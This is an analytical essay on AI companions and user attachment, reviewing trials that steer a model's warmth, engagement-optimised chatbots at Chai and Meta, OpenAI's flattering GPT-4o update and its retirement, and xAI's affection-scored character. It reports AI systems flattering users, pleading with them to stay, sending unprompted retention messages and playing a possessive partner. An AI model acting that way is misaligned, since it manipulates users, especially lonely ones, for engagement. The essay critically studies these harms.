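Everyone in the trial talked to Llama 3.1, a freely downloadable model from Meta, which Kirk and colleagues adjusted with a steering vector. A steering vector is a list of numbers that represents one trait, here relationship-seeking, in the model's internal calculations. Adding the vector while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Multiplying the vector by a larger number first makes the change bigger.

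The researchers randomly assigned each person a strength of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At the two positive settings (the warm versions), the model joked and claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own. At the two negative settings (the cold versions), it was formal and impersonal. At zero, it behaved as usual.

The researchers steered the model instead of giving it written instructions on how friendly to be, because users can persuade a model to abandon such instructions. In a test with simulated users who asked for a change of style partway through, models with written instructions moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

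Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and to use an AI that either did or did not remember earlier chats. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single chat and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

After every chat, participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. Every Friday they rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". About nine in ten of those who started chatting completed the final week, so the late ratings don't come only from the most enthusiastic users.

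### Liking fell as wanting rose

Kirk and colleagues measured liking, the pleasure of talking to the AI, by how engaging and likeable people found it. They measured wanting, the pull to keep talking, by separation distress, using the Friday question.

| Rating, 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold, month's average | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 points higher | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
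| Helpful | No detectable difference | Steady |
| Separation distress | 6.0 points higher | Rose for all, slightly faster for warm |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points higher | Fell for all, slightly faster for warm |

The warm versions' advantage in engagingness shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session while the cold versions' ratings rose by 0.19. Over twenty sessions, each change adds up to a little over 3 points, so novelty decay accounts for only about half of the narrowing. The other half looks like primacy, in which people come to like something more as they get used to it. Weariness with the study can't explain the warm versions' decline, because it would have lowered the cold versions' ratings too.

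A loss of 3 points in 100 is much smaller than the subscription losses of most AI apps, and the warm versions were still ahead when the trial ended. The trial therefore confirms that the appeal of a friendly AI fades, but gives little evidence that it fades quickly.

Separation distress rose by nearly 2 points a week on average, even for people talking to a cold version. The rise was about 0.6 points a week larger for each full unit of warmth, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Most of the overall rise came in the final week, when "finished this week" in the Friday question meant finished for good, whereas in week two it had meant until Monday. People may have been reacting to the approaching end without having grown more attached since week two.

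A trial could separate these possibilities by ending after two weeks for some people and after four for others. If attachment grows with use, the four-week group should be sadder when its trial ends. The 6-point gap between the warm and cold versions is firmer evidence, because users of both versions faced the same ending.

Missing an AI isn't unhealthy in itself. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in good human relationships while attachment deepens. They worry because, as the weeks passed, people grew sadder about being without the AI but felt less understood by it, and feeling understood is one of the main rewards of a close relationship.

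The researchers also looked for attachment in what people did. At the end of the trial, participants could finish immediately or say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time and earned no extra pay. About 44% said goodbye, and their separation distress averaged 65.6, against 35.9 for those who didn't. But the warm versions drew no more goodbyes overall than the cold ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some of them were probably just being polite, and 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative about it afterwards.

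### How many people wanted it more and liked it less

Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen, because averages can hide people whose feelings moved in opposite directions.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0% of participants whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency formation. That figure is easy to overinterpret. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would have been in this group by chance if the two changes were unrelated. The actual share was lower, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together. The grouping also uses only the direction of each change, so a very slight change counts the same as a large one.

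The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version rather than a cold one, one extra person showed the pattern. The published odds imply a rate of roughly 25% with the warm versions and 21% with the cold, so most people who showed the pattern with a warm version would probably have shown it with a cold one too. Talking about emotional topics rather than political ones had an effect of the same size. Companion apps normally offer both warmth and emotional topics, which together produced one extra case for every 11 people.

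### Why moderate warmth had the strongest effect

Engagingness, separation distress, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked when warmth was set to a strength of 0.5. At full strength, people liked the AI less and were less attached to it. An earlier test with 297 people had found the model almost equally coherent at every setting, so garbled language doesn't explain the drop. Kirk and colleagues compare the reaction to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot that looks nearly human.

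They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a strength of 0.28, more than halfway from the neutral setting to the peak.

Because liking and attachment peak at the same setting, a company that tests only what users enjoy could end up with the version that attaches them most. Shorter tests would make the warm versions more tempting, since their advantage was largest in the first conversation. This is good evidence that attachment can be a by-product of training on brief reactions, and it is why Kirk and colleagues want developers to look at longer-term outcomes. The finding would be equally useful to a company that wanted attachment and needed to know the setting beyond which it falls. Companions that beg users to stay may already be past the peak for both liking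 and attachment, which would fit the farewell experiments, where pleading increased users' intent to leave.

Besides friendliness, the vector also changed sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of strengths than the trial used. Some of the warm versions' appeal may therefore have come from agreement rather than affection.

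### What memory added

Half the participants had an AI that received summaries of their earlier chats, including facts about them, their feelings and the advice it had given. The other half had an AI that started afresh every day. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember them, the first group gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 and the second group 33.0.

Yet memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI, and Kirk and colleagues describe its effects across the whole trial as mostly null. Memory did move people about 3 points towards seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool, and made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious. Even among people whose AI remembered nothing, the warm versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the cold ones.

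*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a shorter trial, found something similar. In it, 992 people discussed relationship problems with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. Depending on the condition, the AI had no information about them, a memory of earlier sessions, or a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. How close people felt to the AI depended more on how many times they had talked to it than on what information it had about them. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, designed the trial to detect moderate differences, so it could have missed small ones.

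In their pilot, the researchers also found that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, which they had not intended, so they rewrote its instructions to stop it.

These results cast doubt on Kapex's claim that companion apps lose users because of poor memory. If being remembered barely changes how much people enjoy an AI, better recall is unlikely to keep many of them subscribed. Memory might matter more to people who use an AI for a long project and would otherwise have to explain it again each time, but neither trial tested that.

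Memory hooks can keep users through the prospect of loss as well as through enjoyment. A subscriber may get little pleasure from her companion knowing her sister's name and still be unable to bring herself to erase three years of conversations. Kirk and colleagues compared an AI that remembered with one that didn't, but they didn't test a warning that leaving would erase the user's history, like the one in Character.AI's deletion message.

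Participants also had little chat history to lose. Twenty chats of 5 to 10 minutes total 100 to 200 minutes, about as long as Character.AI's active users spent in the app in a single day, by Apptopia's estimate.

De Freitas describes a survey that comes closer to capturing the loss of a long-standing companion. Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology in the survey, though less than a pet. They didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed than they would be over a favourite app or brand, which suggests they anticipated grief and not just inconvenience. The survey can't show whether they would mourn the shared history or the character itself. An experiment could separate the two by letting some long-term users take their chat history and their companion's memories to another service, then comparing how many of them left with how many left among users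 without that option.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, this time of ChatGPT, which far more people use. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

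Participants talked for little longer than the researchers asked, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and this hardly changed over the month. A few talked for much longer, up to 28 minutes a day. People talked for about 36 seconds a day longer with the expressive voice than with the neutral one.

On average, people ended the month very slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays. People who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. These are the trial's most widely quoted results, but they don't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because nobody was randomly assigned to use it heavily. Fang raised this problem with AI Frontiers in *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, asking whether loneliness causes the extra use or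 the extra use causes loneliness.

With time spent held constant, people randomly assigned to use the expressive voice were less dependent on ChatGPT than those assigned to type. This doesn't necessarily contradict the British trial, in which a warmer manner increased attachment, because ChatGPT's text replies were empathetic 47% of the time, compared with 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the neutral one. Holding time constant also makes the comparison harder to interpret, since the voices themselves affected how long people talked.

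### How talking to an AI changes where people turn next

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* reports another result from the same 981 people, so it isn't independent evidence. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Those who chose their own topics shifted less, and those given impersonal topics hardly shifted.

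The paper explains the shift as path dependence, meaning that earlier choices steer later ones. For example, someone asks a chatbot to help with an apology to her partner, mentions that she feels guilty, and gets a kinder answer than she expected. The next time she is upset, she thinks of the chatbot sooner, and with each visit she becomes less practised at ringing a friend, though she never set out to find a companion. That last point matches what Kirk and colleagues' participants said before their trial began. A third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants.

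Random assignment makes it likely that the personal conversations caused the shift, but they could have done so by making the idea more familiar rather than by being a good experience. One good experience also may not be enough. In the British trial, a month with a warm version raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points out of 100 compared with a cold one, and emotional topics raised it by 7.5. Among people who had only one chat, neither made a detectable difference a month later.

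This kind of attachment has a drawback for a company, because participants became more willing to turn to AI in general and a rival could serve them just as well.

### The case that people stay because it helps

Path dependence may describe people learning that something works, as well as people becoming trapped. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) that people who talked to a companion for 15 minutes felt less lonely afterwards than they had predicted. Their loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, much the same as for people who chatted with a human stranger. Watching YouTube made no clear difference, and sitting alone doing nothing made people lonelier. The groups were small, with 32 to 58 people each.

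In a larger study, people talked to an AI companion with memory every day for a week. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each of the other six, so the chats still reduced loneliness after the novelty faded, at least within the week.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the same model, GPT-4, different instructions and found that warmth helped reduce loneliness. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points when the model acted as a caring companion and by 2.1 when it acted as a formal assistant. It did not change when the model would only do sums, unit conversions and grammar. People felt far more "heard" by the companion, which explained much of the difference. A company that makes its AI affectionate may therefore be improving what its customers pay for.

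The relief doesn't build up. People who only reported their loneliness each day, without talking to the chatbot, also became less lonely over the week. The claim in the 2024 abstract that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week" was replaced by the more cautious "momentary reductions" in the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026).

A momentary benefit can be worth paying for, just as heating a house is worth the bill even though the house will be cold again next winter. If an AI companion makes a lonely woman's evenings easier, she has a good reason to renew each month, even if a questionnaire finds her no less lonely at the end of the year. She would naturally be sad to lose it. On this view, separation distress measures how much the product is worth to her, and a company that keeps her subscribed has earned her money.

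Some evidence on use fits this view. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, the wellness app that never responded manipulatively to a goodbye in the farewell audit. Students who received it had more positive emotions than a control group, and their loneliness fell faster. If those gains keep people coming back, an app can hold its users without guilt cues. The paper also reports that students used the app an average of 3.49 days a week when they were required to use it only twice a week, and attributes this to the app's "intrinsic appeal". But the standard deviation is 3.46, almost the largest possible for a seven-day week. Unless the figure counts something other than days, such as sessions, nearly every student would have used the app either daily or never.

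Falling engagement doesn't always mean falling value, either. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people who used PAIR, an emotional-support agent, for two weeks. They opened it about as often throughout, but the accounts of their troubles that they gave at the start of each conversation shrank by 3.4% a day, or more than a third by the end. Their ratings of its helpfulness rose slightly over the same period, so a company that measured engagement by words typed would have wrongly thought it was losing them.

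The longer trials give this argument less support. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm version had no detectable effect on emotional health (mood, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out all but very small effects. Warm versions lifted people's mood 2.5 points more than cold ones immediately after a chat, but that benefit faded with repetition. Participants who discussed their feelings for a month ended up with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

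Those comparisons show that warmth added no lasting benefit, but not whether the AI helped anyone. To test that, Kirk and colleagues had to compare the month-long group with people who had a single chat, and they hadn't randomly assigned people to those two groups. People who talked about their feelings for a month did no better than the single-chat group.

Two trials that included a control group using no AI also found little lasting effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* found that 21 days of talking to Replika changed people's social health and relationships little compared with playing word games. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-year students. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about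 9% among those who texted another student, and by about 2% among those who texted a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot did improve students' mood. De Freitas notes that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them, and that the chatbot may have had no memory.

The students' behavior afterwards supports the idea that people stay with what helps them. Those paired with an unfamiliar classmate were the most likely to continue, followed by the chatbot group and then the journal writers.

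Students may be a poor test group, though, because they are surrounded by potential friends, and isolated people might gain more. Surveys offer little support for this. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions, although they may already have been worse off before they started using one.

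In a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, researchers tried to establish whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, and people who used chatbots more went on to feel lonelier. The second link appeared with a single question about isolation but not with a broader measure of social connection, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory.

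The value is therefore real but brief, and it comes from the same warmth that produces attachment. This explains why someone opens the app again that night, but not why sadness at parting grows while people feel less understood.

### Nobody could cancel

None of these trials measured whether users would keep subscribing, which is what a subscription company cares about most. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing weeks, so participants had a reason to continue even if they were bored. People in the warm and cold groups dropped out at similar rates, but this is weak evidence that warmth doesn't affect retention. With pay on offer and about 90% of people finishing, there was little room for a difference to appear.

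The participants also hadn't chosen a companion, designed its character or paid for it. Someone who does all three probably starts out more attached than a volunteer assigned a chatbot, and may be quicker to leave if it disappoints them. Repeating the random comparison among new subscribers who were free to cancel could show whether such users respond differently, if researchers asked them each month how much they enjoyed the companion and how they would feel about losing it.

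Kirk and colleagues collected one measure that would come closer. Every week, the AI discussed with participants whether they were willing to continue with the study. The team plans to report those answers separately.

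## What companies have tested, changed and said

Companies' users are free to leave, so companies can test what makes them stay, which the month-long trials did not. Companies have published some of their results, and reporters have uncovered others. Chai, Meta and OpenAI have all judged chatbots partly by how much people used them or how often people returned. There is much less evidence that any of the three tried to make users emotionally attached.

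Critics often merge three claims that need separate evidence. A company is optimising for return visits if it keeps whichever version of its chatbot brings more people back the next day. If its staff then read messages from users who have fallen in love with the chatbot, the company also knows that its choices can cause attachment. It intends attachment only if someone picks a version because users will bond with it.

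### How Chai learned from its users' behaviour

Chai Research, whose app offers characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, gave an early and unusually frank account of trying to keep users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) set out to build chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention". They used GPT-J, a 2021 language model that is tiny by current standards, so their results are dated, but other companies have since used versions of their method.

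They began by training GPT-J further on novels, after finding that ordinary conversation data made it bland. They then used people's behaviour to label millions of its replies as engaging or not. One rule counted a reply as engaging if the user carried on chatting. Another did so if the user didn't press the button for a different reply. A third required both.

For each rule, a smaller model, called a reward model, learned to predict which replies would earn the label. During a live chat, the chatbot wrote four possible replies and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. If affectionate replies kept people typing, the reward model would learn to score them higher, even if nobody had asked for affection. The same would be true of cliffhangers, flirting or better prose.

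Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users, gave a fourth group the chatbot without a reward model, and followed all four groups for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

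These are relative changes, and the paper doesn't give the starting retention rate. If 10 of every 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best version would have raised that to 13.

In the paper's 30-day test, the version that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, while the one that avoided disappointing replies improved it twice as much and barely lengthened conversations. These results don't support the abstract's claim that making conversations up to 70% longer "translates to" a gain of more than 30% in retention. A company that wants to keep subscribers may therefore gain more from reducing bad replies than from prolonging conversations.

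The timing also makes slow-growing attachment an unlikely explanation for most of the gain. The gain rose with the logarithm of the number of days, so if it started near zero, more than half of it had appeared within a week. Bonds can form quickly, but better replies are a simpler explanation for such an early gain. Chai didn't measure how users felt, so the paper doesn't establish which explanation is right.

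Chai also tested choosing each reply from sixteen candidates instead of four. This made conversations nearly 14% longer but quadrupled the computing needed to write the replies, so the researchers stayed with four.

Since then, Chai has continued to treat heavy use as a mark of quality. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a follow-up paper, says that retention may not match "the metrics that are of true interest" and adds a measure of time spent. In *Strategic Round II*, a company timeline, Chai credits the 2023 reward model with a "huge boost" in day-30 retention. In a June 2025 press release, Chai advertised that its users spent 196% more time in the app than ChatGPT's users did, in 30% more sessions, which means that its sessions were on average more than twice as long as ChatGPT's (CHAI, 2025).

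CHAI has emphasized safety more in its recent publicity. In July 2026, while Apple was reviewing its app, the company announced $100 million in annual recurring revenue, and its founder called the latest version the safest so far (CHAI, 2026).

### When return visits are part of the treatment

Training a chatbot to bring people back can also serve users. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes work on Ash, a mental-health app. As at Chai, one model writes several replies and a second model picks among them, based partly on whether the user is predicted to return.

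The paper argues that people have to return to get better, which is hard to dispute, since an app can't treat someone who has left. It also cites a link between heavier use of Ash and greater improvement on a depression questionnaire, but this is weaker support because people who feel better may be more inclined to keep using the app. The paper presents retention as one measured outcome, not the objective, but a returning user would count as a success on that measure whether she is recovering or can't do without the app.

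### Flattery and warmth in larger tests

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of training for engagement, published by Meta, describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It defines the goal as improving the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is roughly the share of days in a test week on which people chatted, and depth is how much they chatted if they chatted at all.

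Meta tested eight new versions on randomly chosen users after the public launch in July 2024. Seven raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Breadth reflects return visits only within a week, so these tests don't establish longer-term retention.

To train its chatbot, Meta relied mainly on trained annotators, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. The company also tried learning from users' reactions, but found that people often gave thumbs-up ratings at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. Training on these ratings could reward the pleasantries instead of what had actually satisfied people, and make the model more flattering. Meta therefore used the ratings only to help select training examples.

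Ingratiating behaviour could arise this way without anybody wanting it. The company noticed the risk and partly avoided it, though Nie and colleagues present flattery as a fault in the training signal rather than a danger to lonely users. The response measures they list cover matters such as tone, refusals and formatting, but not attachment.

Pushing harder didn't always work, either. Meta's twelfth version used far more emojis and scored very well with a reward model trained on user conversations, but depth fell by 2.9% when real people tried it. Some of the improvement in other versions had little to do with personality. Letting users ask characters for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%, and Meta attributes a further 2.1% rise mainly to pictures that characters sent unprompted.

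A field experiment on Agnes AI, a general-purpose assistant based in Singapore, better isolates the effect of personality. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report randomly giving 9,586 new users a warm or a neutral version of the assistant for 18 days in December 2025. Both versions used the same model. The warm version was instructed to "build connection" and to make upset users feel heard and understood "above all else", while the neutral version was instructed to solve problems and use few words.

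People with the warm version exchanged 24.2% more messages and started 8.1% more sessions. The increase in sessions was small in absolute terms, about one extra session for every seven or eight users, because the average user had fewer than two sessions in the whole period. After the first session, the number of sessions that began with social talk rose by 49.4%. But the chance that a user would have at least one such session rose by only 1.2 percentage points, so part of the increase came from a small group returning more often.

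The warm version had about 3% more sessions in the first six days and 25% to 30% more afterwards, although the later estimates are imprecise. In the British trial, however, the warm versions' advantage in ratings shrank over the month. People may return more often to a warm AI even as they enjoy it less, but Li and colleagues can't confirm this because they recorded only behaviour.

This is the best published evidence that warmth brings back people who are free to leave. But the neutral version was told to be "authoritative" and to embody "stoicism", so some of the gap may come from people avoiding a stern assistant. Li and colleagues, one of whom works for the company behind Agnes, also warn that the personality that gets the most use isn't always the most valuable, because extra conversation uses computing power.

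Role-play users may care less about being comforted and more about having a convincing character. *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations* (2024) compared role-play models and found that reply length, human-likeness and a consistent personality affected retention, but empathy and taking the initiative had no detectable effect.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows how a side effect of training can get through a commercial test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives the most detailed account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team.

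OpenAI engineers made many candidate updates to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that people preferred the replies of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users too much.

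OpenAI agrees with much of this in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It says that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, that it launched the update because test users liked it, and that this was "the wrong call". It also says its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

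OpenAI says it examines "usage patterns" in such tests, but it doesn't say that return visits helped HH win. That claim comes from the four employees. It is consistent with the company's account, and it would matter a great deal if internal records confirmed it.

The flattery seems to have been unplanned. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes this weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen cases in which the chatbot's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happened generally. Training probably produced the flattery, which then did well in the user test.

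The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. After complaints, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. The company restored a version from March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also too flattering. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding.

### "Not time spent"

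In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, OpenAI said that it didn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But OpenAI does track how many people return each day, week or month, and treats their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

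Nothing in the reporting contradicts the claim about time. OpenAI also gives up less than the claim suggests, because ChatGPT's subscribers pay a flat fee. The inference from return visits to usefulness is weaker. The employees said people returned more often to HH, yet OpenAI decided within days that it wasn't fit to use.

OpenAI has since acknowledged part of this problem. In its August statement, it said it had changed how it used feedback and was looking for better ways to tell whether ChatGPT helps people in the long run, since someone can like an answer that does them no good. It didn't explain there how it would tell a useful habit from emotional dependence.

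### What happened when GPT-4o disappeared

Later that month OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was less validating, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users said they had lost a friend. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), the company reversed the removal within 24 hours because paying customers asked it to. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that OpenAI brought the model back only for paying subscribers.

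OpenAI (2026) later gave two reasons for the reversal. Some Plus and Pro subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and they had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The first reason has nothing to do with attachment, since a novelist halfway through a draft may want the same model for the next chapter without being emotionally attached to it.

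The episode shows that affection for a model can be strong enough to change a company's plans, and that people would pay for access to it. It is poor evidence that OpenAI had planned to profit from the bond. If OpenAI had been counting on attachment to GPT-4o to keep its subscribers, it would hardly have removed the model without making sure they could still get it.

OpenAI says that feedback from the protest "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Letting people choose fits the view that users want warmth. But OpenAI also knew by then that some subscribers would badly miss the warmth it was adding if it were taken away.

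On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, since it required a paid plan and most users had none. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT daily, so even 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand. OpenAI retired the model on 13 February, as its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms.

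Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users responded to the model's retirement by building their own versions. Attachment to a particular model can therefore drive customers away from a company as well as keep them. No public figures show how many people cancelled, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the retirement cost the company.

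OpenAI introduced advertising on the Free and Go plans days before it withdrew GPT-4o, according to AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). The timing is weak evidence of a link, because the subscribers who had asked for GPT-4o back were on Plus and Pro. But advertising does give OpenAI a new reason to want long conversations from Free and Go users.

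### Replika's removal and xAI's affection levels

In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, which it had sold as part of its paid subscription. Reuters reported that users found their companions suddenly cold and grieved for them as they would for a partner. In late March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

As with GPT-4o, the distress was real and the company gave in to existing customers. But many of them had also lost something they had paid for, which can anger people who aren't attached. Replika's decision to remove the feature is evidence against the idea that it put attachment above everything else. It later restored the feature only for people who already had a companion, which suggests that it cared about keeping them.

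xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went in the other direction. In July 2025 it added animated companions to its Grok app, at first for paying subscribers. The best known, Ani, had an affection score that rose or fell according to what the user said, and higher levels unlocked more revealing clothes and sexual content. As with Replika's relationship levels, somebody had to design that.

Users also circulated what they said were Ani's instructions, which described a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user. If the text is genuine, xAI explicitly instructed the character to be possessive, but it may have done so to entertain people who enjoy that kind of fiction. The company has published nothing on whether the levels kept anyone subscribed.

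### Messages from a friend

Ordinary advice on retention rarely mentions emotional bonds. In *7 Ways AI-Native Companies Can Improve User Retention*, Kim (2024), an a16z investor who once ran Snap's growth team, recommends getting people to the useful part of a product quickly, then lists methods such as notifications, streaks, personal summaries and status for heavy users. Kim also warns that some users may not be worth keeping. RevenueCat's later advice comes closer to attachment because it covers emotional value as well as personal history and reminders.

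Ordinary methods of keeping users work differently when the product is a character. Kim observes that people find a notification annoying when it seems to come from a company but welcome it when it seems to come from a friend. An AI companion can be both a company's product and a friend. When a language app reminds someone to take a lesson, the reminder is plainly advertising, but the same reminder may feel kind when it comes from a character who "was thinking about you".

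Meta has confirmed testing customisable chatbots that message users unprompted. In July 2025 Business Insider described leaked guidelines for contractors helping to train the chatbots. A chatbot could follow up within 14 days if the user had started the conversation and sent at least five messages, and it was to stop if the user didn't reply. According to the documents, the aim was to bring users back and retain them.

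That is clear evidence of optimising for return visits, but the chatbots were also limited to one unanswered message, and a company trying to exploit guilt as far as it could would not stop there. The guidelines also had the chatbots draw on earlier conversations, so even friendly, brief messages used what people had said before to bring them back. No published results show whether the messages worked, or whether people who replied did so from affection, curiosity or politeness.

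Zhu writes that most operators consider companion apps among the hardest mobile products to keep users on, and that most apps built around conversation struggle once the excitement of launch fades. A well-timed message is therefore attractive to a company, whether or not the company sees it as a way to build attachment.

### Companies that gave up some use

Some companies have accepted less use of their products. Late in 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters, after limiting them to two hours a day. It did so under legal pressure, so the decision is better evidence of the legal risk of keeping those users than of the company's own preferences.

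Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep adverts out of its assistant, Claude. In its published guidelines, it also instructs Claude not to flatter people or optimise for engagement or reliance. Anthropic still earns more when people stay, because it sells subscriptions. The announcement and guidelines show what Anthropic says it wants, but not how Claude behaves when a lonely user says goodbye. Flourish's record in the farewell audit is stronger evidence on that point, because researchers tested what the app did.

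OpenAI's case shows that restraint can be hard to maintain. Outside experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was safer for vulnerable users. But in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

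OpenAI could have met its target for daily users without building attachment, by offering better search, faster answers or a cheaper plan. The complaint about connecting with users is stronger evidence of pressure toward attachment, because it describes the loss of a warmer manner as a commercial problem.

### What companies knew, and what they intended

There is good evidence that OpenAI knew about the risk of attachment long before the GPT-4o episodes. Replika was using OpenAI's technology in 2020, and many of its users fell in love with their companions. OpenAI's staff argued in memos and on Slack about emotional manipulation. Some thought supplying Replika was too risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

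In 2024, outside testers of a more human-sounding voice told ChatGPT "I'll miss you" when their work ended, and the new voice prompted OpenAI to begin the studies with MIT. In May 2025 the company admitted that it hadn't yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its pre-launch checks. That autumn it estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people.

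This doesn't establish that OpenAI knew HH was winning its test because people were becoming attached. They might have come back for the praise, or because the answers seemed better. But it does mean the company had reason to check, and let a measure it couldn't fully interpret outweigh its own staff's doubts.

Chai was aware of the issue too. The notes to *Blurring Reality*, a sponsored interview with Chai's founder and two engineers, list users' deep emotional bonds and the ethics of "attention hacking" among the topics. This is little evidence of how carefully Chai handled the risk, since both careful and careless companies can discuss a risk openly.

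Intent is hard to prove for companion apps because a bond is part of what they sell. A company that advertises a girlfriend means users to feel something for her. Ani's affection score and the Agnes instruction to "build connection" show that somebody wanted a relationship of some kind, but not that anybody wanted users to find leaving painful.

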